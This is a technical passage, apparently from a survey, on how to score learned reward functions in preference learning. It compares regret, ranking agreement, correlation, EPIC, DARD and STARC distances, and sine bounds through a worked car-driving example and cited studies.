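The second condition is twice the first, so the tester can drop one of them. Estimate B, (0, 1), meets all the conditions. Estimate A, (1.2, 1), fails because it gives −0.6 in the second. The tester can check the conditions without seeing the weights, by asking whether the agent prefers Careful to Fast and Careful to Detour. The inequalities are strict to exclude ties. With weights of (1.125, 1), for example, Careful, Steady and Fast score the same, and the agent might take any of them.

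When the human can't write down their weights, Brown and colleagues learn the weights from comparisons, then build the test from the human's answers. To allow for some tolerance, they keep only pairs whose estimated rewards differ by at least ε, and the agent must agree with the human on all of them. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 comparisons. A pilot with real people's answers reached 72% accuracy.

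This second test can be stricter than the definition it approximates. The true rewards of Steady and Detour differ by 1.0, and Estimate B ranks them in the wrong order. If the test includes that pair, B fails, even though the user loses no reward when the robot acts on B.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two environments can be enough to certify an agent for every environment with the same states and reward function. In each state, the agent can stay put or gamble between the best state and the worst. The tester sets the probability of winning slightly below the state's reward (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) in the first environment and slightly above it in the second. An agent that always stays in the first environment and always gambles in the second must value every state almost as the human does. But the tester has to be able to build any environment and observe the agent's whole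 policy, so this seems unlikely to work for a real car.

### Behaviour, and only the top choice

The main argument for regret is that users judge a robot by what it does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith note that people have no interest in the weights inside a motion planner. If two estimates lead to the same drive, a score that separates them measures a difference the passenger will never notice. This seems right as long as the robot keeps doing the task on which the experimenter scored it.

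Gleave and colleagues raise an objection that applies when the task changes. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks A first, then C, then B. The robot goes to A and its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the user's least favourite. Regret depends only on the top choice, so a mistake in ranking the others doesn't affect regret until the top choice is unavailable. Estimate B contains such a mistake. If roadworks ruled out Careful, the planner would choose Detour, the worst of the three remaining trajectories.

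Averaging over many instances partly answers the objection, because the option that comes second in one instance may come first in the next. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) train on a single environment and use regret in 100 unseen ones as their main score. In one of their tasks, an assistant picks one of 100 flights, and each test environment has a new set of flights with random features. A learner that has misjudged one feature will almost certainly lose reward in some of these environments, but it might well lose none in a driving study with five hand-picked starting positions for the other car.

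## Ranking agreement: ordering trajectories as the true reward does

Estimate B has a regret of zero even though it ranks Detour above Steady and Fast. Ranking agreement counts such mistakes. The experimenter orders a set of trajectories twice, once by true reward and once by learned reward, and measures how often the two orders agree.

### Counting pairs

The simplest version is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the learned weights put in the right order. The four trajectories of the car example make six pairs:

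| Pair | Higher true reward | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and Steady | Careful | wrong | right |
| Careful and Fast | Careful | wrong | right |
| Steady and Fast | Steady | wrong | right |
| Careful and Detour | Careful | right | right |
| Steady and Detour | Steady | right | wrong |
| Fast and Detour | Fast | right | wrong |

Estimate A orders 3 of 6 pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and Estimate B orders 4 of 6.

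Kendall's tau puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1. If P pairs are in the right order and Q in the wrong one, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. Estimate A has a tau of 0, and Estimate B has a tau of 0.33.

Ties need a convention. A common variant, tau-b, is

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

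where X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned weights and Y the number tied only under the true ones. Weights of (1.125, 1), for example, give Careful, Steady and Fast the same reward and put all three above Detour. Three pairs are then right, none is wrong and three are tied, so τ_b = 3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71. Counting only correct pairs would give these weights 3 out of 6, the same as Estimate A, which gets the three tied pairs wrong.

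Accuracy and tau depend only on the order of the rewards, so they stay the same when an experimenter changes a feature's unit, multiplies a weight vector by a positive number or adds a constant to every reward.

### From the angle to misordered pairs

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ranking agreement is simply related to the angular error. Whether two weight vectors agree on a pair of trajectories depends only on the difference between the trajectories' features, δ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B). The user prefers ξ_A if w* · δ is positive, and the learned weights rank ξ_A higher if ŵ · δ is positive. The learner gets the pair wrong when the products have opposite signs.

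Picture the plane that contains w* and ŵ. In this plane, the line at right angles to w* separates the differences that the user likes from those the user dislikes, and the line at right angles to ŵ does the same for the learner. The two lines cross at the angle θ. The vectors disagree only about differences that fall between the lines, in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. If the differences point equally often in all directions, the wedges contain 2θ out of a full circle of 2π, so

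share of misordered pairs = θ/π, and τ = 1 − 2θ/π

With more than two features the rule is the same, because only the part of δ that lies in this plane affects either product.

| Alignment | Angular error | Misordered pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 14% | 0.71 |
| 0.707 | 45° | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 0 |

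The rule makes alignment easier to interpret because it translates an alignment of 0.95 into about one pair in ten being in the wrong order. But it is far off in the car example, where it predicts that Estimate A misorders 3% of pairs and Estimate B 25%. The true figures are 50% and 33%. The feature differences among Careful, Steady and Fast are all multiples of (−4, 4.5), and this direction happens to lie in the 5.2° wedge where A's ordering differs from the user's, so A misorders all three of their pairs.

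### When features vary unequally or together

In most tasks, feature differences don't point equally in all directions. Some features vary more than others, and some vary together, as when a faster car also gets closer to its neighbours. An experimenter can allow for this by replacing the cosine of the weights with the correlation of the two rewards across trajectories. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. Across trajectories, the learned reward has variance ŵᵀΣŵ, the true reward has variance w*ᵀΣw*, and their covariance is ŵᵀΣw*. The correlation is therefore

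ρ = ŵᵀΣw* / √(ŵᵀΣŵ · w*ᵀΣw*)

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, ρ is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise it is a cosine weighted by the features' covariance, so an error in the weights matters more when it changes the trajectories' rewards more. A feature with the same value in every trajectory does not affect ρ, although an error in its weight would lower the ordinary cosine.

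This removes the dependence on units. Measuring a feature in a larger unit increases its weight and decreases its standard deviation by the same factor, so every product in the formula stays the same.

Over the four car trajectories, the correlation with the true reward is 0.60 for Estimate A and 0.19 for Estimate B. A's correlation is far below its alignment of 0.996 because progress and the risk score have a correlation of −0.99, so nearly every gain in progress comes with a loss in safety. The two almost cancel in the true reward, which varies by only 1.5 while each feature varies by 9, and overrating progress by a fifth is enough to upset that balance. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 would not reveal the problem, because it corrects for differences in variance and not for correlation between features. The two variances are already almost equal, so A's alignment would still be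 0.996.

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the rule for misordered pairs holds again, with the correlation in place of the cosine:

share of misordered pairs = arccos(ρ)/π

This is because the difference between two random trajectories can be written as δ = √2 Σ^(1/2) z, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Then w · δ has the same sign as (Σ^(1/2) w) · z. Since z is equally likely to point in any direction, the argument about wedges applies to the transformed vectors Σ^(1/2) w* and Σ^(1/2) ŵ, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ.

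In the Gaussian case with a correlation of 0.95, the learned weights misorder 10% of all pairs. They misorder 38% of pairs whose true rewards differ by a tenth of the typical difference (the standard deviation of differences between random pairs), but only about 0.1% of pairs that differ by the full typical difference. Most of the mistakes are therefore between trajectories that the user values almost equally.

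The four trajectories here are far from a Gaussian distribution. The arccosine rule would predict that A misorders 29% of pairs and B 44%, so it even ranks A and B in the wrong order. In a real study, counting the misordered pairs directly is safer and takes at most two weighted sums per trajectory.

### Scores that count confidence

Pairwise accuracy counts a narrow mistake and a large one the same. Held-out log-likelihood penalizes large mistakes more, because it falls further when the learned weights give the correct answer a very low probability. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) uses a version of this measure to compare two reward functions, scoring one on queries whose correct answer is the option with the higher reward under the other.

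They also use the ρ-projection, which they take from earlier work by Balakrishnan and colleagues. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation.) It turns a reward function into a list of probabilities, one for each trajectory in a fixed set:

exp(R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(R(ξ₁)) + … + exp(R(ξ_N))]

The projection lists, for each trajectory, the probability that a softmax user with a given reward function would pick it out of the whole set. The distance between two reward functions is the straight-line distance between their lists. In the car example, the true weights give Careful, Steady, Fast and Detour probabilities of 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, and Estimate B gives them 0.62, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.37. Because softmax exponentiates rewards, the projection depends mostly on the trajectories with the highest rewards.

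| Score over the four trajectories | True weights | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Correlation with true reward | 1 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Mean log-likelihood of the correct order | −0.38 | −0.52 | −2.17 |
| ρ-projection distance | 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Estimate B orders more pairs correctly than A but does worse on every other score in the table. A's three mistakes are on pairs whose learned rewards differ by only 0.3 or 0.6. B gives Detour a learned reward 8.5 higher than Fast's, and this one pair accounts for about two thirds of B's total log-likelihood.

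Part of that penalty comes from the length of B's weight vector, which affects log-likelihood but not ranking. Dividing B by ten would raise its mean log-likelihood from −2.17 to −0.69, about the same as random guessing. Log-likelihood is therefore a better measure of how well the weights predict a user's answers than of whether they order trajectories correctly.

### Scoring with real people

Unlike alignment and regret, ranking agreement can be measured without the true weights, because the experimenter can check how many of a real person's held-out answers the learned reward predicts.

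In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a Fetch robot a variant of mini-golf. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and each person privately scored eight targets. Three learners each asked 15 questions, and each person also answered five random questions as a test. The first learner modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, which can represent curved functions, and chose its questions actively. It predicted 74% of the test answers. A learner that modelled the reward as a weighted sum of speed and angle predicted 62%, as did a Gaussian process trained on random questions.

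With real people, however, 100% accuracy is usually impossible because their answers are noisy. In the car example, a simulated user who follows the softmax model would pick the better trajectory in only 69% of comparisons, averaged over the six pairs, so even the true weights would predict only 69% of the answers. Estimate A would predict 53% and Estimate B 57%, so noise also shrinks the gaps in accuracy between estimates. An accuracy of 74% might therefore be close to the best possible or well below it. Asking each person some of the questions twice would help determine which.

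Simulated users don't have this problem, since the experimenter can test against noiseless answers. Bıyık and colleagues did so in their simulations.

### Comparing rewards without whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually assigns a number to every step, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of these numbers. Two different reward functions can still rank trajectories the same way. For example, a designer might add a bonus whenever the robot moves closer to its goal and an equal penalty whenever it moves away. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for a part that depends on where the robot starts and ends. The general version of this technique, potential-based shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor.

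If all trajectories share the same start and end, shaping adds the same constant to each trajectory's total reward, so the correlation between total rewards doesn't change. It does change when the starts vary. Gleave and colleagues show this on a simple task where an agent moves along a line from a random start. Two equivalent rewards, one of them shaped, should have a distance of 0, but their distance based on this correlation was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

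Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes the shaping. It replaces the reward of each step by a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation E is an average over random actions A and independently drawn random states S and S′. If a potential raises the reward for arriving in s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by the amount needed to cancel this. Any two functions that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical version. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ of the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it to the Pearson distance:

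D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This measure ranges from 0, when the rewards match up to scale, to 1, when they are opposite. It is the square root of the weight error ½(1 − cos θ), with the cosine between the weights replaced by a correlation between the rewards.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K measures how much more often the best policies take some step than that step occurs in the chosen set. The bound guarantees that regret approaches 0 as D does. With γ = 0.99, however, it equals 1,600K‖R‖D, so it limits regret only weakly at a distance of, for example, 0.2.

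Drawing S and S′ independently creates steps that no robot could make, such as jumping across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that such steps never appear in training, so a learned reward's values for them are unreliable. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the robot could reach, or nearly reach, from the current ones.

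They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm, with neural networks as reward functions. One network had learned from reward values and the other from comparisons. Policies trained on them earned true rewards of 82 and 33, respectively.

| Distance to the true reward | Learned from reward values | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| DARD | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Pearson distance without canonicalising | 0.371 | 0.370 |

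EPIC put the worse network closer to the true reward. DARD ordered the networks correctly, though the gap between their distances was small compared with the difference in behaviour. It also needs a model of the environment that stays valid when the robot is in use. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD sensitive to noise when nearby steps all have almost the same reward, as with short time steps and a smooth reward.

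These corrections seem unnecessary in most cases when the reward is a weighted sum of trajectory features. The two options in a query usually start from the same state, and the experimenter can compute the correlation directly from complete, feasible trajectories.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is tau-b between a person's preferences and a reward function's ordering of the same trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to help people who write reward functions by hand. In their example, a car receives a reward of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected reward of 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings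 of these four options match on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a TAC of 0.67.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the TAC helps people set reward weights. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad. They tried to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. After each change of weights, all participants could see each clip's total reward, and six also saw the TAC.

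The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents from the group with the TAC landed on the pad in an average of 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it (p = 0.04). Participants with the TAC also reported a lower workload (2.8 compared with 4.1). The groups were small, and the 20% average comes from a single participant whose agents nearly always succeeded, while the other four participants' agents never did.

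The individual results also show that higher ranking agreement does not always come with better behaviour. For all three participants with a TAC below 0.5, the trained agents never landed on the pad. But one participant's weights had a TAC of 0.68 and a success rate of 0%, while another's had a TAC of 0.62 and a success rate of 100%. Agent training, which is used here in place of a planner, may explain some of this mismatch because it can fail even with good weights.

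### Ranking well and choosing badly

Even with a perfect planner, ranking agreement and regret can come apart almost completely. Take 100 trajectories, which make 4,950 pairs, and consider two learned orders:

- **The worst trajectory moves to the top and the rest stay in order.** Only the 99 pairs that include this trajectory are wrong, so the accuracy is 98% and tau is 0.96. The planner picks the worst trajectory, and regret is as large as it can be.
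- **The best trajectory stays at the top and the rest are reversed.** Only the 99 pairs that include the best trajectory are right, so the accuracy is 2% and tau is −0.96. The planner picks the best trajectory, and regret is zero.

A weighted sum of a few features can't produce every possible order of trajectories, but one rare feature is enough to produce something like the first case. If only one trajectory in the set leaves the road and the learned weight for leaving the road has the wrong sign, that trajectory can move from last to first while the others keep their order.

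The mini-golf study contains a milder case with real people. The weighted sum and the Gaussian process trained on random questions both predicted 62% of the test answers. When the robot played the shot that each learned reward ranked highest, participants rated the weighted sum's shots 3.4 out of 9 and the Gaussian process's shots 5.1. A weighted sum of speed and angle always has its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, so that model could predict many comparisons correctly and still never produce a shot aimed at a target in the middle.

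Ranking agreement is a poor substitute for regret when the robot only carries out its top choice, but it is more useful when that choice may become unavailable.

### Which trajectories to rank

Ranking scores depend on the set of trajectories, much as regret depends on the instances. Adding the Crash trajectory from the discussion of regret, with no progress and a risk of −20, to the car example gives every estimate four more correctly ordered pairs, because they all rank Crash last. Estimate A's accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and its correlation with the true reward from 0.60 to 0.997, but the planner still chooses Fast when using it. Such an extreme trajectory affects tau less than correlation, but a set with many obvious failures would raise tau too.

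Random trajectories cause a related problem. Bıyık and colleagues found that a simulated car steered at random mostly moves a little forward and backward, and that a robot meant to hit a falling capsule mostly misses it. A random test set would therefore mainly measure how well the learner ranks uninteresting behaviour. They instead used Poisson disk sampling, which rejects any trajectory whose features are too close to those of one already in the set. But when the set was too large, uninteresting trajectories dominated again, and random questions could seem as good as carefully chosen ones.

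For the TAC, Muslimani and colleagues took trajectories from partly trained agents, with equal numbers from low, medium and high levels of performance. Because people can't rank very many trajectories, the team tested smaller sets by using them to score 54 reward functions on a grid-world task and comparing the scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation with the full results was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories and 0.98 for sets of 100. Twelve may be enough to separate good reward functions from bad ones in this small task, but probably not to compare two learning methods that are nearly equal.

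The set should also resemble the situations in which the robot will use the learned reward. If people compare trajectories in a simulator but the reward is for a real robot, Ellis and colleagues recommend scoring the learned reward on trajectories of the real robot. If the robot will plan with the learned weights, there is also a case for including many near-optimal trajectories, because the planner has to choose between them. Their true rewards are close together, so accuracy will be lower than on a random set, and the experimenter should report how much the trajectories in misordered pairs differ in true reward.

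But a set with only good trajectories can fail to reveal a serious fault. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was less than 0.001 on steps taken by an expert, who never goes near the spot, and 0.017 on steps taken at random. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward functions in the experiment. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the researchers mixed expert and random behaviour, which took the agent around the wall and then away from the goal.

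## When a small angular error hides a large loss

Wilde and colleagues note in their work on scale feedback that an alignment below 1 does not directly indicate how well a robot will behave. The angular error does, however, limit how much true reward the robot can lose for a given distance between the features of two trajectories. If that distance is large, the loss can be large even when the angular error is small.

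### The sine bound

Let δ = φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂) be the features of the truly best trajectory minus those of the trajectory that the planner chose. The regret is w* · δ. Since the planner chose ξ̂, the learned weights must score it at least as high as ξ*, so

ŵ · δ ≤ 0

The angle between δ and ŵ is therefore at least 90°. The true weights are only θ away from ŵ, so the angle between δ and w* is at least 90° − θ. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and cos(90° − θ) = sin θ. For θ up to 90°, this gives

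regret = w* · δ ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖δ‖ sin θ

For true weights of length 1, the regret is at most ‖δ‖ sin θ.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) proves that this bound is the best possible. The paper studies a decision-maker who learns hidden weights by seeing, after each decision, what an expert would have done. If the true weights have length 1 and no two options are more than 1 apart in their features, the worst regret over all possible sets of options is exactly sin θ when θ is below 90°, and 1 when θ is 90° or more.

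| Alignment | Angular error | sin θ | Largest loss the bound allows for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.045 | 0.8 |

The bound shrinks slowly as alignment approaches 1. Raising alignment from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts its distance from 1 by a factor of ten, but cuts sin θ only by a factor of about three.

The last column applies the bound to the car example, where the true weights (1, 1) have length 1.41 and the largest distance between two trajectories is 12.4, between Fast and Detour. At an alignment of 0.95 or 0.99, the bound is larger than 1.5, the difference between the best and worst true rewards, so it rules out nothing. It becomes informative only above an alignment of about 0.996.

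Besbes and colleagues also use the angle to decide which weights to plan with. Suppose the true weights are known only to lie in a set of candidates. Planning with the axis of the narrowest cone around that set guarantees a regret of at most the sine of the cone's half-angle, and for some sets no other choice does better. If all candidates lie within 10° of the axis, for example, the regret is at most 0.17 per unit of feature distance. The posterior mean, which most preference learners use, may lie closer to one side of the set. But the guarantee requires error-free answers, because a noisy user's answers never rule out a candidate completely.

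### Where the choice jumps

In the car example, the loss reaches the bound. Suppose the learned weights are (p, 1), where p starts at the correct value of 1 and increases. The planner keeps choosing Careful until p = 1.125, where Careful, Steady and Fast all tie. The angular error there is 3.4° and the alignment is 0.998. Just past this point the planner chooses Fast, and regret jumps from 0 to 1.0. The difference in features between Careful and Fast is (−8, 9), which has a length of 12.04, so the bound at the jump is

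1.414 × 12.04 × sin 3.4° = 1.0

At Estimate A, with an angular error of 5.2°, the bound for this pair has risen to 1.5, but the regret is still 1.0.

An experimenter who has a list of trajectories can find these switching points in advance. For each inferior trajectory, its loss divided by ‖w*‖ ‖δ‖ is the sine of the smallest angular error that could make the planner choose it over the best one. This angle is 3.4° for Steady and Fast, and 71.6° for Detour, so any estimate within 3.4° of the true weights has zero regret in this instance. Reporting the smallest angle next to the alignment would help readers judge whether an alignment of 0.99 is good enough for the task.

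Wilde and Alonso-Mora explain why such jumps are common. A planner that chooses from a finite set of paths returns the same path for a whole region of weights, so the true reward stays constant while the estimated weights remain in that region and changes abruptly when they cross its edge. Planners that work in continuous space can also produce jumps. If a robot has to get around an obstacle, many weights lead to the tightest possible path around one side. Once the weight on path length is high enough, the planner switches to the other side.

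The loss grows gradually if the robot can trade off its features smoothly. Suppose the features of the available trajectories fill a disc. The best point for any weights is then on the rim, in the direction of those weights, and the range-normalised regret is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the learned and true weights. Some studies report this same quantity as the weight error. At an alignment of 0.998, the regret would be about 0.1% of the range, whereas the car's user loses 67% of the range just past the jump. Treating an alignment of 0.99 as nearly perfect is reasonable for the disc, but not for a set with long straight edges and corners.

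Reinforcement learning has the same geometry. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so some corner is always optimal. If the angle between the true reward and an imperfect substitute is small enough, the same corner is best for both. Past a critical angle, the trained policy jumps to a different corner.

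Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments and gradually increased how strongly the agents optimised them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The imperfect rewards ranged from close copies of the true reward to nearly unrelated ones, so 19.3% is not a failure rate for small angles.

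Estimate A produces the same pattern. A car earns an average true reward of 0.75 if it picks one of the four trajectories at random, 0.86 if it picks by softmax on A's learned rewards, and 0.5 if it always takes the trajectory that A ranks highest. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping the optimisation early to avoid this drop in true reward. Most planners in preference learning optimise as fully as they can, which makes them vulnerable to small errors of this kind.

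### Unbounded loss at any alignment below 1

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first theorem seems to contradict the sine bound. Under the theorem, the difference between the best attainable true reward and the reward the robot collects is unbounded at any alignment below 1, however close. They add that the same holds for the mean squared weight error.

A small angular error can hide a large loss even when the planner chooses between only two trajectories. Suppose the true weights on progress and negative risk are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1.01, 1), which gives an alignment of 0.99999. Compared with the best trajectory, the alternative has t more units of progress and 1.005t more units of risk. It is 0.005t worse for the user but scores 0.005t higher under the learned weights, so the planner chooses it for every positive t. The user's loss is 5 when t is 1,000 and 5,000 when t is a million.

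The same construction works for any estimate that is not an exact positive multiple of the true weights. Some feature difference δ then has w* · δ > 0 and ŵ · δ < 0, and scaling up δ makes the loss arbitrarily large.

The theorem and the sine bound are compatible because the theorem doesn't limit how far apart the features of two trajectories can be. In a real instance, the length of the road and the time available limit that distance. If it is never more than Δ, regret is at most ‖w*‖ Δ sin θ, which goes to 0 as alignment approaches 1. For example, with true weights of length 1 and four features between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 2, and an alignment of 0.99 limits regret to 0.28.

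The theorem is therefore a good reason not to compare alignments across tasks without knowing the range of the features, but a weaker reason not to use alignment within one task.

### What makes a small angle costly

Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they do not derive which kinds of features make the problem worse. The sine bound and the car example suggest several conditions:

- The trajectories are far apart in their features, perhaps because the experimenter adds the features up over a long path or measures them in small units.
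- Large gains in one feature nearly cancel large costs in another.
- A feature with a small weight can take very large values.
- The planner has few options near the best one, so that a small change in the weights leads to a very different trajectory.

When gains and costs nearly cancel, the user can lose most of the attainable reward even though the absolute loss is limited. Suppose the car can choose only between Careful, with a true reward of 1.5, and a faster trajectory with t more units of progress and t + 1 more units of risk. The faster one is always worth 0.5, so choosing it always costs the user two thirds of the attainable reward. But the error that leads the planner to choose it gets smaller as t grows:

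| Extra progress | Extra risk | Progress weight at which the choice switches | Angular error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 11.3° | 0.981 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.125 | 3.4° | 0.998 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 0.3° | 0.99999 |

This condition is probably common, since researchers use preference learning mainly for tasks with trade-offs, such as speed against safety. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 doesn't remove the condition.

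Scaling does help when a feature with a small weight takes large values. Suppose the first feature is the share of the route that the car completes, and the second is the number of centimetres by which it crosses the lane marking. The true weights are (1, −0.05), so the user mildly dislikes each centimetre. The learner gets the sign wrong and estimates (1, 0.05). The alignment is still

(1 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.05) / (1 + 0.05²) = 0.995

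| Trajectory | Route completed | Centimetres over the line | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses the line | 0.9 | 100 | −4.1 | 5.9 |

The planner chooses to drive a metre over the line, and the user loses 5.1. If the second feature were measured in metres, the true weights would be (1, −5), the learned weights would be (1, 5), and the alignment would be −0.92. The robot makes the same mistake in both cases, but it is visible only in the second score. A learner could plausibly make this mistake if few of its queries included a car crossing the line, since few answers would then contain information about that weight.

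### Equal alignment, unequal reward

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a robot moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs. The user weights path length and jerk (how abruptly the motion changes) equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates of these weights, here called L and M, are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both have an alignment of 0.98, or an angular error of 11.3°, and the same mean squared weight error.

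| | True reward, first instance | Relative reward | True reward, second instance | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best path | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
| L's path | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| M's path | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

L is better in the first instance and M is better in the second, where the goal is in a different place. (The paper gives M's second relative reward as .1, but M's path has the same true reward as the best path, so it should be 1.) A score computed from the weights alone could not reflect this reversal, because the weights are the same in both instances.

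The losses in this example are at most 8%, so it is stronger evidence that alignment can't rank two estimates than that high alignment can hide a large loss. The paper's experiments with random weights include more serious cases. For one simulated user in two instances of a similar task with three features, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had relative rewards below 0.25. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call these solutions highly suboptimal. But they normalised the relative rewards within each plot, so a value below 0.25 does not necessarily mean that the user lost three quarters of the attainable reward.

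A second theorem in the paper applies to behavioural scores. An estimate that earns a relative reward close to 1 in a training instance can still earn one arbitrarily close to 0 in some test instances, so replacing alignment with regret on a single instance would not solve the problem. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several test instances, perhaps chosen adversarially to find the estimate's worst failures.

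### What STARC metrics guarantee

The sine bound has a counterpart for reward functions that assign a number to every step. Skalse and colleagues define STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which compute the distance between two such functions in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a canonical version, which removes differences that don't affect how the function orders policies.
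2. Divide each canonical version by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The first step removes potential shaping, as EPIC does. It also removes differences in how a reward depends on the next state if the average stays the same. For example, suppose a grasp succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for every attempt, so both get the same canonical version. One way to compute it is

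c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a random next state drawn from the environment's actual dynamics, and V(s) is the expected future reward from state s under some fixed policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on regret. Let J*(π) be the expected true reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) its expected learned reward. For any two policies where Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁), the upper bound is

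J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U × (max J* − min J*) × distance

The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen metric but not on the two reward functions. If π₁ is the truly best policy and π₂ is the planner's choice, dividing both sides by the range gives a bound on range-normalised regret.

Under the lower bound, there is always a pair of policies in which the truly better one has no higher learned reward than the other, and the loss is at least the product of the range, the distance and another constant, L. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case. But the planner may not choose either policy in that pair, so a large distance does not show that the robot will lose any reward.

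These results partly support using alignment as a measure. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two reward functions after projecting them onto the directions in which policies can differ. Karwowski and colleagues use this projected angle directly. For weighted sums of features, the ordinary angle between weight vectors gives the same kind of guarantee within one environment, provided that no feature or weighted combination of features has the same value for every policy.

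The guarantee's usefulness depends on the constant. In the car example, the longest distance between two trajectories is 12.4, and the set of trajectories is 1.05 wide at its narrowest. The ratio of these is 11.8, so range-normalised regret is at most 11.8 sin θ, whatever the true weights. At an alignment of 0.99 this limit is 166%, which is uninformative because range-normalised regret cannot exceed 100%.

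Without the projection, alignment can be badly misleading. Suppose the experimenter adds a third feature to the car example that equals 1 in every trajectory. True weights of (1, 1, 100) and learned weights of (−1, −1, 100) have an alignment of 0.9996 but rank the four trajectories in exactly opposite orders. The example is artificial because no comparison could teach the robot the third weight. However, Skalse and colleagues find a similar weakness in EPIC.

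EPIC's canonical version of a reward retains differences in how the reward depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues exploit this by taking a reward function and its negative, shrinking both, and adding to each the same large component, chosen so that it doesn't affect how policies rank. The two resulting functions still rank policies in opposite orders, so regret is as large as it can be, but their EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to 0.

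This is consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC. Their bound is proportional to the size of the whole true reward function, including parts that don't affect behaviour, so it can be far larger than the reward at stake. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way in every environment, so a large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret, even in the worst case.

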